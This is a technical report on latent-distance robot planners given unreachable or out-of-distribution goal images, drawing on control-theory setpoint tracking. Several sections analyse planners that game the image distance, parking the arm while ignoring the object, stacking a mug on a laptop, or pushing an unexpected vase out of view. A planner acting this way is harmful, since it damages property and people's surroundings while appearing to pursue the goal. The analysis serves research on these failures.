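# Latent-distance planners given unreachable, infeasible or out-of-distribution goals

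## How a latent-distance planner works and how a goal can be out of reach

A latent-distance planner controls a robot or simulated agent and receives its goal as an image. An encoder network turns the goal image and the current camera image into embeddings (each a vector or a grid of vectors). A second network, called the world model or predictor, estimates how the current embedding would change if the agent took a given action. The planner then executes the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. Users don't need to write a reward function for the task, and they can use the same two trained networks for any goal they can photograph.

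Most current planners of this kind follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to predict the embedding of one view of some data from the embedding of another, such as the next video frame from the current one. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the name JEPA-WM for planners whose predictor learns from this prediction error alone. Unlike older latent world models such as PlaNet and Dreamer, these planners are trained without rewards or image reconstruction.

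However, a photograph of a goal may show an arrangement that the robot cannot produce, or one that it could have produced earlier but no longer can. The planner's behavior then depends on the details of its loop.

### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm stands over a table and the user supplies a photograph of the same table with a cup on a tray. The encoder maps the camera image to an embedding z and the photograph to an embedding g. The planner draws a set of candidate action sequences, initially at random. For each candidate, the predictor estimates the next embedding from z and the first action, then estimates the following one from that result and the second action, and so on for a fixed number of steps, called the rollout horizon. The candidate's score is the distance between the last predicted embedding and g, where lower is better. In the basic version, the intermediate embeddings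 do not affect the score.

The systems measure that distance differently. For V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner for real robot arms, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use the L1 distance:

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − g‖₁

Here a is the whole action sequence, s the current position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, and P(a; s, z) the embedding that the predictor arrives at after the last action. The L1 distance takes the difference in every entry, drops the sign and adds everything up. An embedding in V-JEPA 2-AC is a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 entries each, so the sum runs over some 360,000 numbers. LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present in *LeWorldModel*, has only 192 numbers per image and uses the squared Euclidean distance:

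C(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − g‖₂²

where ẑ(a) is the predicted embedding at the horizon. Squaring gives large mismatches more weight: an entry that is off by 2 adds 4 to LeWM's cost and would add 2 to an L1 cost. When Terver and colleagues compared L1 and L2 costs, the L2 version planned better with every model and setup they tried. Their own cost has a second term, the distance between the predicted and the desired proprioception (the robot's reading of its own position), with a weight of 0.1 in the simulated tasks that use it. The goal in those tasks is therefore a picture plus a few coordinates.

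Nearly all of these systems search for a low-scoring action sequence with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples repeatedly. In LeWM, the first round draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution with mean zero and unit variance and scores each with the world model, where lower is better. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, computes their mean and spread, and draws the next 300 from a normal distribution with those values. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given pose, LeWM runs up to 30 rounds, which means scoring up to 9,000 candidates for a single plan. The distribution narrows each round, and its final mean becomes the plan.

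In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the final mean, which the standard Push-T planner executes, from the best-scoring candidate found during the search. The two can differ because the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right of it may lead straight into the obstacle. Maes and colleagues add that CEM is not guaranteed to converge to the best plan, and that the search becomes harder to apply as the action space grows.

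Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The usual remedy is model-predictive control (MPC), in which the planner executes the first part of the plan, takes a new image, and plans again. Systems differ in how much of the plan they execute before replanning. V-JEPA 2-AC executes one action. LeWM plans five blocks of five actions and executes all 25. In the Push-T runs that Jia and colleagues study, the planner executes the whole plan and does not replan. A planner that stops early scores the end of the horizon but executes only the beginning of the plan. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch can make a good model look bad. They repaired LeWM-style planning on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, by scoring the point where execution stops.

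The planner repeats its cycle until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its step budget, according to *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). On the simulated benchmarks, success is judged from the simulator's record of object positions, not from the planner's latent distance. Push-T, for example, counts a full success when the joint position error of pusher and block is within 20 units on a 512 by 512 canvas. A real robot has no simulator to provide this check. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues give V-JEPA 2-AC three goal images in sequence, showing the object in the grip, near its destination and in place. The planner works on them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively, switching by step count without a separate check that the gripper holds anything.

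### The main systems

DINO-WM is the oldest of the relevant planners. It builds its predictor on DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers trained on a very large collection of images, and keeps that encoder frozen. *DINO-WM* (2024) includes runs on Push-T and in a maze that start from the same image and differ only in the goal image. For each run, it shows the frames the model predicted for the plan beside the frames the environment produced. These runs show the appeal of the approach, since changing the task requires only a new goal image.

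V-JEPA 2-AC applied latent-distance planning to real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, without task or success labels. They tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings, using one uncalibrated camera and running ten trials per task in each laboratory. The planner moved the hand to the pictured position in every trial, and came within 4 cm of the target in the three runs they plot. It was less reliable at grasping, succeeding in 65 percent of trials with a cup and 25 percent with a box. It carried a held object to the pictured place in 75 percent of trials, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80 percent and the box in 65 percent. Octo, a baseline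 robot policy trained by imitation, completed the same pick-and-place tasks in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

For these results, every action that CEM samples for V-JEPA 2-AC must lie within a small range around zero, which Assran and colleagues translate into a hand movement of at most about 13 cm. They set this cap because larger movements are rare in the training recordings and the predictor is less accurate on them. The cap also limits how far the arm can move before the camera takes a new image, which affects what a bad plan can do. In the comparison with a video-generation model, V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action ahead with 800 samples and ten rounds of refinement, and took 16 seconds to choose each action.

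Terver and colleagues studied which design choices matter in this family of planners. They varied the encoder, the predictor, the training loss and the search, then combined the best options into their own model. This report reserves the name JEPA-WM for that model.

On Push-T, it succeeded in 70 percent of runs, compared with 66 percent for DINO-WM. On Wall, where an agent has to find the door between two rooms, it succeeded in 79 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for DINO-WM.

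LeWM is a small model with 15 million parameters. It trains its encoder and predictor together on a single GPU in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Training the two together can cause collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to nearly the same vector, making both the prediction error and the distance to any goal tiny. LeWM avoids this with an extra training term that forces the embeddings to spread out.

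Liu and colleagues add the robot's measured physical state to the training signal. They compared their planner with published results on LeWM's four tasks. In the table, PLDM is an earlier model that also learns its encoder from scratch, and Cube is a task where a simulated arm moves a cube.

| Success rate (%) | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
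| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
| LeWM | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 85 | 98 | 87 |

Newer systems have scored higher. *LeWAM* (2026), which combines a learned policy with a search through the model, reports 98.7 percent on Push-T, 100 percent on Cube, 93.3 percent on Scene and 74.0 percent on Puzzle.

### An answer to every goal

The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest cost (the argmin). Any finite set of candidates has a lowest-cost member, so the loop always returns an action. The planner has no output that means "this cannot be done". Terver and colleagues note that their own method searches for an action sequence without any theoretical guarantee that the plan is feasible.

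CEM uses the costs only to rank the candidate sequences. If 100 were added to every cost, CEM would select the same 30 sequences and compute the same mean, and the robot would make the same movement. If all 300 candidates end far from the goal, the search still selects the 30 least bad as elites and converges on them just as it would on good ones. The planner computes the distance remaining at the end of the best plan, which might serve as a warning, but does not use it that way.

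The planner treats a sequence of null actions like any other candidate, so the robot stays still only if that sequence, or one close to it, scores best. In some setups, the search doesn't start from null actions. For their simulated tasks, Terver and colleagues sample actions in normalized units, where zero means the average action in the dataset rather than no movement.

A planner cannot tell from the leftover distance alone whether a goal is impossible or the search was poor, so a rule that stops the robot when the distance is too large may also stop it when the goal is within reach. Jia and colleagues give a Push-T example in which the best of 900 recorded CEM candidates had a cost of 0.33, while the action sequence known to solve the task had a cost of 0.091 by the same measure. The goal was within reach and the model gave the working plan a better score, but the search did not find it.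 In 17 of the 20 failures they examined in that set, the known solution had a lower cost than every recorded candidate.

### How a goal can be out of reach

Testing whether a goal is infeasible requires a definition of "infeasible", and Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) give one in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They study agents that use a learned model to generate their own intermediate targets, some of which are impossible, and they train a separate network to reject those. Their definitions also apply to goals supplied by a user, because they involve only a starting state, a policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) and a target.

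Let D be the number of steps until an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π first satisfies the target g. For a time limit of τ steps, the feasibility of the target is the probability

p(D ≤ τ) = p(D = 1) + p(D = 2) + … + p(D = τ)

The target is τ-feasible if this probability is above zero and τ-infeasible if it is zero. Feasibility therefore depends on the policy, and a pose that a skilled operator reaches every time may have probability zero under a given planner. A goal that the agent would reach once in a million attempts counts as feasible, so anyone deciding whether a robot should try will want a higher threshold.

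Zhao and colleagues sort single target states into three classes, assuming the agent has no time limit. G.0 contains the states that some policy can reach from the agent's current state. G.1 contains targets that are not real states of the environment. G.2 contains real states that the agent cannot reach from its current state but might have reached from another.

Their example is a small grid game. The player crosses a field of lava to find a sword and a shield, needs both to defeat a monster, and can never drop either item. The states therefore fall into four groups, according to which items the player holds. Once the player picks up the sword, every state without the sword is unreachable for the rest of the game. A target image that shows the player empty-handed then changes from G.0 to G.2, even though the image itself is the same. An image with no player in it is G.1 throughout the game.

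For a planner with an image goal, G.1 includes goals such as an edited photograph of a cup hanging in mid-air. The encoder still returns an embedding for it, because it accepts any picture of the right size. G.2 is harder to spot because the picture is ordinary. In one of the simulated arm tasks in Terver and colleagues' training data, the arm sweeps a puck off a table. After a successful sweep, a photograph of the puck on the table shows the scene as it was seconds earlier, and if the arm cannot reach the floor, no plan will bring that scene back. A test for this kind of goal has to use the current state as well as the goal image.

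Other goals belong to G.0 but are too far away, which makes them τ-infeasible for the agent's τ. The step budget is a hard limit, so no planner can reach a goal that takes 60 steps in 50. The rollout horizon limits only how far ahead the planner can predict. For example, if V-JEPA 2-AC has a horizon of one action and the target is 40 cm from the hand, no candidate gets there and the best first plan leaves 27 cm to go. Replanning can still cover the distance in four actions because each one brings the hand closer. A short horizon becomes a problem when the way to the goal first leads away from it. Assran and colleagues say that picking and placing without intermediate images needs longer-horizon planning for this reason. Terver and colleagues had to design easier versions of the pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, because the existing ones were too long for their planner.

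A robot may also be able to reach the state shown in a goal image but not reproduce the image itself. If the photograph comes from another camera, or shows a human hand where the robot has a gripper, the robot's camera will still record a different image even if the arm puts the cup exactly where it should go. Such a goal is G.0 if judged by the position of the cup, but may be unattainable if judged by an exact match of embeddings, and the planner has only the embeddings. V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to the viewpoint even when the goal image comes from its own camera, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

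The remaining case is a goal unlike the networks' training data. Such a goal may still be feasible. For example, an unfamiliar object on a familiar table may be easy to move. However, the encoder may map the goal image to a misleading point in the embedding space, or the route to the goal may pass through states for which the predictor gives poor estimates. The cases can also overlap, as with an edited photograph of a floating cup, which shows an impossible state and is probably unlike the training data.

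Zhao and colleagues prove that when a target stands for a set of states, it is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible. Most goal pictures stand for sets in this sense, because a user who photographs a cup on a tray will usually accept any position on the tray. The cost function, however, measures the distance to one particular embedding, which includes the picture's shadows and background.

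### The goals in the benchmarks

All the success rates above were measured on goals that there was good reason to think reachable, and usually on goals that an agent had already reached. For LeWM's benchmark, Maes and colleagues pick a random state from a recorded episode as the start and the state 25 steps later as the goal. They note that this ensures the goal is reachable. The agent has a budget of 50 steps. Liu and colleagues use the same protocol. In the Push-T tasks of Jia and colleagues, the simulator replays an expert's actions from the starting state and the last frame becomes the goal image, so every task has a recorded solution.

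This convention is useful because a failure on a task with a known solution can be attributed to the planner, and researchers can then ask what went wrong, as Jia and colleagues do. But it also removes nearly every difficulty described earlier. A later frame of the same episode shows a state that exists and can be reached from the start within the time limit. The frame was taken by the same camera, with the same body in view, and comes from the kind of data the networks were trained on.

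For Wall and for the maze, Terver and colleagues draw start and goal at random from the simulator, so no recorded trajectory shows that the goal can be reached from the start. In practice the goals still seem to be feasible. Jia and colleagues wrote a script that walks through the door in Wall, and it reached the goal in all 64 of their tasks, including 25 that the CEM planner failed. Terver and colleagues are stricter on Push-T, where they choose pairs with the goal exactly one planning horizon from the start, because their planners do not solve longer tasks well.

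A score of 98 percent on Push-T means that the planner nearly always reaches the block pose that a recorded episode reached 25 steps after the same start. The score does not cover unreachable goals, so it would be the same even if the planner responded to a pose outside the canvas by pressing the block against the edge until its budget ran out.

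## What "as close as possible" means when the goal is infeasible

Given an unreachable pose, a planner might make the pusher hold the block against the edge of the canvas until its budget runs out, but this is only a guess. To see when the guess is right, suppose that the predictor is exact and that the search always finds the plan with the lowest cost. The planner's behavior on an infeasible goal then depends only on the cost function and on what the agent can physically do.

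### The nearest reachable state

Let R_H(s) be the set of states in which the agent can end up after H actions, starting from state s. For LeWM's plans, the set holds everything that 25 simulator steps can bring about. An exact predictor gives each plan the embedding of the state in which the plan really ends. Picking the cheapest plan therefore amounts to picking a state:

s* = argmin over s′ in R_H(s) of ‖E(s′) − g‖

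where E is the encoder and g the goal's embedding. If the goal lies in the set, the minimum is zero and the planner goes there. If the goal is infeasible, the planner goes to whichever member of the set looks nearest to it, and some distance remains. The residual distance is what remains at the best state the agent can ever reach.

The distance to an infeasible goal can still fall to zero, because two different states can share an embedding and an encoder may discard the detail that makes the goal impossible. If the goal photograph shows a red mug, the robot has only a blue one, and the encoder ignores color, the distance can fall to zero just as it would if the robot had reached the goal.

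Replanning does not remove the residual, but under these ideal assumptions it never increases it. If the scene stays unchanged when the robot stays still, the current state belongs to R_H(s), so each full plan ends at least as close to g as it began. The distance falls or stays level from one full plan to the next until no plan of H actions can reduce it. The agent may stop short of the best state it could ever reach, because getting there may first require moving away from the goal for longer than the horizon. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes the same difficulty for distant but feasible goals. An irreversible action can make the shortfall permanent by making better states unreachable.

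When a goal is infeasible, the distance measure also affects which reachable state is best. Suppose a goal has two features, both equal to 1, but the agent can only reach states in which the features add up to at most 1. If the squared errors in both features count equally, the nearest reachable state is (0.5, 0.5). If the first squared error counts nine times as much, the nearest is (0.9, 0.1), which almost achieves the first feature but misses most of the second. If (1, 1) were reachable, both measures would select it because its error would be zero, though the weights may still affect how easily a search finds it.

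In most latent planners, nobody has set those weights. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives the raw cost of one such planner as the squared difference averaged over 256 image patches, with 1,280 numbers per patch. All 327,680 terms count equally, so a mug's effect on the cost depends on how many patches it covers and how strongly the encoder responds to it.

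### Unreachable setpoints in control engineering

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone planned in embedding space. They call the value at which a system should settle, such as a reactor temperature or a joint angle, the setpoint. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) calls a setpoint reachable if the system has an equilibrium there that satisfies both its equations of motion and its hard limits. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) points out that an operator who does not know the system well may easily ask for an unreachable setpoint.

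Unlike a latent planner, classical MPC with a terminal constraint requires every plan to end at the setpoint or in a small region around it. If no plan can do so, the optimization has no solution and the controller has no command to send. This can happen even when the setpoint is reachable, if it is too far away to reach within the horizon. In an example from Limon and colleagues, a controller with a three-step horizon is heading for one setpoint when the operator asks for another on the far side of the state space, and the problem immediately becomes unsolvable.

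The remedy, which dates from 2008, is to let the controller choose a substitute target, called the artificial reference. In its simplest linear form, the controller chooses a series of inputs u_k together with a substitute state x_a and input u_a, so as to minimize

Σ (‖x_k − x_a‖²_Q + ‖u_k − u_a‖²_R) + V_o(y_a − y_r)

where the sum runs over the steps k = 0 to N − 1, subject to

- x_0 = the current state, and x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k
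- (x_k, u_k) ∈ Z at every step
- x_a = A x_a + B u_a, with (x_a, u_a) strictly inside Z
- x_N = x_a

The matrices A and B describe how the system moves, Z is the set of permitted states and inputs, and Q and R are weights. The output at the substitute state is y_a, and the output the operator requested is y_r. The sum penalizes distance between the system and the substitute target, and the last term, the offset cost V_o, penalizes distance between y_a and y_r. The third condition requires the substitute to be a state where the system can stay.

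The request y_r appears only in the offset cost, not in the conditions, so no request can make the problem unsolvable. Krupa and colleagues state two guarantees. If the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step even if the request changes. If the request stays fixed, the system converges to the reachable output with the lowest offset cost, which is the request itself whenever that is reachable.

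The system converges to the best reachable point because, once it has settled near the substitute, the controller can lower the total cost by shifting the substitute a small fraction ε of the way toward that point. The shift adds a tracking cost proportional to ε² but reduces the offset cost by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so the total always falls if ε is small enough. *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems* (Limon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2008) shows this convergence in a simulation of a system that can hold any output between −4.95 and 4.95. Given a target of −5.5, the system moved to the closest admissible steady state, 0.55 short of the target. When the target was then changed to 2, the system reached it.

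An older, simpler design keeps the unreachable setpoint in the cost instead of replacing it with a reachable one. The usual stability proofs then fail because they rely on a cost that is zero along the target path and positive elsewhere. As Batkovic, Ali and colleagues explain in *Model Predictive Control with Infeasible Reference Trajectories* (2021), no path the system can follow has zero cost when the reference is infeasible. In *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), Rawlings and colleagues developed a new method of analysis for this case and proved that their controller is stable at the best steady state. Batkovic and colleagues get a similar result for moving references by subtracting the cost of the best feasible path, plus correction terms that cancel along the path. This leaves the best plan unchanged but makes its cost zero, so the usual proof applies again.

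*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, a survey by Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), reports the result whose setting is most like that of a latent planner. If the horizon is long enough and the system and cost meet some technical conditions, plain MPC settles near the steady state closest to the unreachable target, even without a substitute target or any condition on where plans end.

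### What the latent planner does without

Getting as close as possible to an infeasible goal is an accepted policy in control engineering, and engineers can prove that the system ends in a sensible state. Their proofs rely on several things that a latent planner does not have.

One is the constraint set Z. An engineer can use it to require that a tank not overflow or that a hand stay above the table, and every step of every plan must comply. Latent planners sometimes limit the inputs, as Assran and colleagues do by capping the hand movements of V-JEPA 2-AC, but they have no comparable limit on states, because an embedding has no entry labeled "height of the hand". The embedding may still contain that information. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, built latent planners that observe scenes as 3D point clouds, and found that a linear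 readout recovered positions well on Push-T, Reacher and Cube (R² of at least 0.94). An engineer could presumably put a limit on such a readout, but the standard cost function doesn't include one.

The usual latent planner also doesn't require a plan to end in a steady state. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes, it ranks candidates only by the distance at the end of the plan. A plan that tosses a mug so that it passes the right height at the last predicted step would score very well, even though the mug is on the floor a moment later. A single frame gives little protection against this, since a mug at rest and a mug in flight can look the same. Plain MPC adds up the cost over every step, so a plan gains less from passing through a good state than from staying there.

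*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller on an industrial computer that converges to the closest admissible steady state, as measured by two matrices, T and S. The engineer sets these matrices, so an engineer who cares more about pressure than temperature can make the controller give up temperature first when it cannot achieve both. Someone who gives a latent planner a photograph as its goal does not choose how closeness is measured.

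The guarantees in control engineering depend on the model matching the real system. Gracia and colleagues list what happens when it doesn't: a permanent offset from the target, broken limits, or an optimization with no solution. To handle this, they add a disturbance estimate, tighten the limits, and replace some hard constraints with penalties. Convergence to the nearest point also requires the set of reachable steady outputs to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Otherwise, according to Köhler and colleagues, the system generally settles at a local minimum. A wall in a room breaks this condition, and so does a table full of objects that a robot has to reach around. Borrowing the artificial reference would therefore not give a household robot the full guarantee.

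### A mug and a missing shelf

A small example with invented numbers shows how the measure of closeness picks the near miss. The goal photograph shows a mug on a shelf, with the robot's arm drawn back to one side. Someone has since taken the shelf down. Suppose that the embedding distance behaves like this:

cost = 5 × (arm error)² + (mug error)² + w × (scene disturbance)²

The arm has a weight of 5 because it fills more of the picture than the mug. Scene disturbance is how visibly the other objects' positions differ from those in the photograph, and w is how strongly that difference affects the embedding. The missing shelf adds the same amount to every plan, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The robot has three options.

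| Plan | Arm error | Mug error | Disturbance | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pose the arm, leave the mug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack the mug on other objects | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.96 |

With w = 1, the planner builds the stack. With w = 20, it puts its arm in the pictured position and leaves the mug alone, which is useless but harmless. The behavior changes at a w of about 9.3. Between there and about 65, stacking the mug would still score better than doing nothing, and the robot doesn't do it only because posing the arm scores better still. Moving the arm accounts for most of the available gain in this example.

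The encoder determines the 0.3 for the disturbance, regardless of what the objects are worth. If a shifted napkin and a toppled glass change the embedding equally, they receive the same penalty. Harm that leaves no trace in the final image receives no penalty. For example, if the stack rests on a closed laptop and cracks the screen inside, the image is the same as if the screen had survived, so the plan still scores 0.25 for any value of w. The same is true of anything that breaks outside the camera's view.

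A large w is not always protective either, because the planner measures disturbance relative to the photograph rather than the room as it found it. Suppose someone put a vase on the table after taking the picture, and the vase alone adds a disturbance of 0.3. With w = 20, the objective is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8 if the robot only poses the arm, and 1 if it also pushes the vase out of view. The same weight that prevented the stack now makes the planner prefer to remove the vase, as would any w above zero in this simple model.

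### The condition for a destructive near miss

With an exact search, the planner takes a harmful action when

min C(a) over harmful plans < min C(a) over harmless plans

where C(a) is the predicted cost of plan a, and doing nothing normally counts among the harmless plans. Some harmful plan must be predicted to beat the null action and every other harmless one. Any margin will do, since an argmin doesn't require a worthwhile improvement. A threshold on the gain would change that, but the standard loop has none.

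This condition also applies to feasible goals, but it is much harder to meet there. If a harmless plan reaches the goal exactly, its cost is zero, the minimum, so a harmful plan can at best tie with it. When the goal is infeasible, the best harmless plan usually ends some distance from it, at a cost r above zero, and the planner prefers any harmful plan with a predicted cost below r. The larger r is, the more room there is for such a plan. In the mug example, r is 1, and the stack has a lower cost whenever w is small enough.

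A large remaining distance does not guarantee that the planner can find a way to reduce it. In Push-T, a block at the edge of the canvas is still far from an off-canvas pose, but the simulation contains nothing else to break. A short horizon also matters, since stacking a mug takes many movements and the distance may not fall until the last of them. CEM may never sample a plan that complicated. These limits come from the particular setup, though, and better search or a longer horizon would weaken them.

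The costs in the condition are also predicted, and real predictors make mistakes. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes planners that favor a shortcut that looks close to the goal in the embedding space, but the agent cannot complete it within its action budget. A robot could therefore cause damage while trying to get close to the goal and still not get close.

### Tests with impossible goals

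No known experiment has recorded what a latent-distance planner does to a scene when given an impossible goal image. The account above is therefore mostly inferred from the cost function. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up in simulation, where the software already tracks the objects' positions.

Oberweger and colleagues came closest to a direct test, though that was not their aim. They wanted to give their planner a target position instead of a scan of the finished scene, so they trained a small network to turn coordinates into a goal embedding. In the Cube task, the coordinates specify where the cube should be but not the arm's pose, so the network learns to output roughly the average of the embeddings for all the arm poses that go with that cube position. That average may not be the embedding of any real scene, and Oberweger and colleagues note that the planner may then be steering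 toward a point it cannot reach.

They compared this version with one that also receives the current embedding, which narrows the possible arm poses. Each success rate comes from ten sets of 50 episodes. With their Point-Delta-JEPA model, the planner succeeded in 72.0 percent of episodes without the current embedding, 82.4 percent with it, and 84.2 percent when it had an actual scan of the goal. With their Point-LeWM model, the three rates were practically the same, at 65.2, 66.0 and 65.4 percent.

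This is mildly reassuring. A planner aiming at a possibly unattainable embedding still put the cube in the right place most of the time, and its success rate was at most about 12 percentage points below that of a planner with an actual scan of the goal. But the evidence is thin. Oberweger and colleagues did not measure how far the averaged embeddings were from attainable ones. They also tried a network that draws a single plausible embedding instead of averaging. It too did worse without the current embedding, by 4.4 points with one model and 7.2 with the other, so averaging may not be the main cause of the loss. Above all, the task was always feasible, because the cube could reach its target, and the success rates don't measure side effects.

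*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether robots that take instructions in words abstain when they should. Its instructions tell the robot to decline if the requested action is physically infeasible in the scene. A latent planner that received the same request as a picture would have no way to decline, so it would need a rule for refusing before anyone could score it on such a benchmark.

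## Matching the appearance of the goal instead of its state

The goal embedding describes a whole image, but the task usually concerns one object in it. A plan can therefore lower the distance by matching parts of the goal image that have little to do with the task.

The robot may put its arm in the pictured pose but leave the object where it is. It may put another object in the pictured object's place, or hide something that doesn't match by covering it or pushing it out of view. Researchers have measured arm matching in detail in latent planners, but the known cases of substitution and hiding come from other kinds of system.

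### Early visual planners

This problem appeared in robotics before planners used embeddings. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes planners that predict future camera images and compare them with a goal image. The simplest comparison adds up the squared differences between pixels. The paper reports that large parts of the image, namely the arm and shadows, dominate this sum. A common failure was that the planner matched the arm's position in the goal image and ignored smaller objects.

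One way around this is to leave the arm out of the goal. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had the user mark a pixel on an object and the position where that pixel should end up. Their planner chose the pushing motion most likely to bring the pixel there. After each action, an optical flow algorithm, which estimates how each part of an image has moved since the last frame, updated the pixel's position.

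The method failed when the arm passed in front of the object. The tracked pixel was then on the arm, so the planner moved the arm to the goal position instead of the object. In one example, the goal was to leave a can where it stood. The arm moved in front of the can, the estimated position shifted, and the arm later bumped into the can. The pixel cost had no term for the can itself, so it could not distinguish moving the arm from moving the can.

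Ebert and colleagues handled occlusion by letting the predictor copy pixels from earlier images, so that an object hidden behind the arm can reappear later in the prediction. They also compared each new camera image with the first one, and optionally with a goal image, to find the object again. In one of their examples, the match with the goal image failed because the object was still too far from its position in that image.

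### How much the arm counts

An encoder trained on many images might represent a small object more strongly than its share of the pixels would suggest. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested this on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They placed the arm and the object independently of each other, in 30 arrangements per task, and computed what they call the exchange rate:

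exchange rate = (distance caused by moving only the hand 5 cm) / (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by the success threshold)

The success threshold is the largest error in the object's position that still counts as success. If the exchange rate is above 1, correcting a 5 cm error in the hand's position lowers the cost function more than finishing the task does.

For JEPA-WM, which compares DINOv2 features, the rate was between 2.6 and 14 on all nine tasks that involve an object. With raw pixels it was between 6.3 and 35, so the encoder helps, but not enough. V-JEPA 2 and SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, gave roughly the same range as DINOv2. CLIP, also trained on captioned images, was neutral on the plate-sliding task and ranged from 1.9 to 16 on the other eight. The robot's patches fill about half the image but account for 72 to 79 percent of the squared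 feature distance.

The features do contain the object's position. Sakib and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict that position from a weighted sum of the same frozen DINOv2 features. Its error was 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, which is accurate enough to tell success from failure. The whole-image distance gives this information little weight.

The exchange rate compares two small errors near the goal. An object still at its starting position will usually add more to the distance, so the rate alone doesn't prove that a planner would ignore it. Sakib and colleagues therefore also ran the planner, replacing the learned predictor with a copy of the simulator to rule out prediction errors. The simulator played out every candidate plan exactly, and the encoder still scored the last frame against the final goal image. The planner solved none of the 72 episodes, twelve on each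 of six object tasks. It did close a drawer in every episode of a control task, presumably because the hand pushes the drawer shut on its way to the pictured pose.

They then changed only the target. The planner received the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode instead of the final goal image, and it solved 65 of 72 episodes. It solved 6 of the 12 pushing episodes and 59 of the 60 others. The cost function still weighted the arm as heavily, but when the arm closely follows a demonstration, the object moves as it did in the demonstration, so matching the arm is enough. Because the method needs that demonstration, it is not a usable controller, and the result shows the best that nearby targets could achieve.

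All 72 tasks were feasible, and each had an action sequence that would bring the distance to about zero. The search probably missed these sequences because the hand must first go to the object, which moves the arm away from its pose in the goal image.

The same thing happens on Push-T when the goal is far away. With goals 150 steps from the start, LeWM succeeded in 5 percent of runs and often moved the pusher into place but left the block behind. When Sakib and colleagues compared pairs of states, the state with the better block pose had the smaller latent distance to the goal only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, even though a linear probe recovered the block's position almost perfectly from the same embeddings (R² of 0.98). The paper also finds that far from the goal, the distance no longer indicates which way to move, which probably adds to the failures at this range.

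Parking the arm is usually a harmless failure, and a planner that hardly responds to objects is also unlikely to stack or throw them. But the exchange rate also determines how far the planner will displace an object to get its arm into position. Suppose the object is already where the photograph shows it, the hand is 5 cm short, and the hand can only cover those 5 cm by knocking the object off its target by the success threshold. Moving the object would add between 1/14 and 1/2.6 of the latent distance that moving the hand would remove, so the planner would knock the object away if its search considered both that plan and stopping short. Sakib and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their numbers.

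### Why an infeasible goal makes it worse

As a simplification, the cost of a plan can be split into three parts:

C(a) = C_arm(a) + C_object(a) + C_rest(a)

The split only approximates real embeddings, because each patch's features also depend on the rest of the image. It is still useful for comparing feasible and infeasible goals.

When the goal is feasible, some plan brings all three parts to zero. A planner that parks its arm and stops with C_object remaining has missed that plan. Stronger search, a longer horizon or a nearer target may help the planner find it, as the demonstration frames did.

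Now suppose the object is bolted down. C_object is then the same for every plan, except for what the arm covers, so it drops out of the comparison just as the missing shelf did. The ranking of plans depends on the arm and the background, and the plan that moves the arm to the pictured pose may now be the true minimum. If it is, better search would only make the planner find it more reliably.

If the robot can move the object part of the way, or make the scene look partly right by other means, those plans are also candidates. All of them are partial matches because no plan can match the goal completely. In the mug example, the choice among such plans depended partly on an invented weight of 5 for the arm. The exchange rate is a different quantity from this weight, but it suggests that a weighting that favors the arm is realistic.

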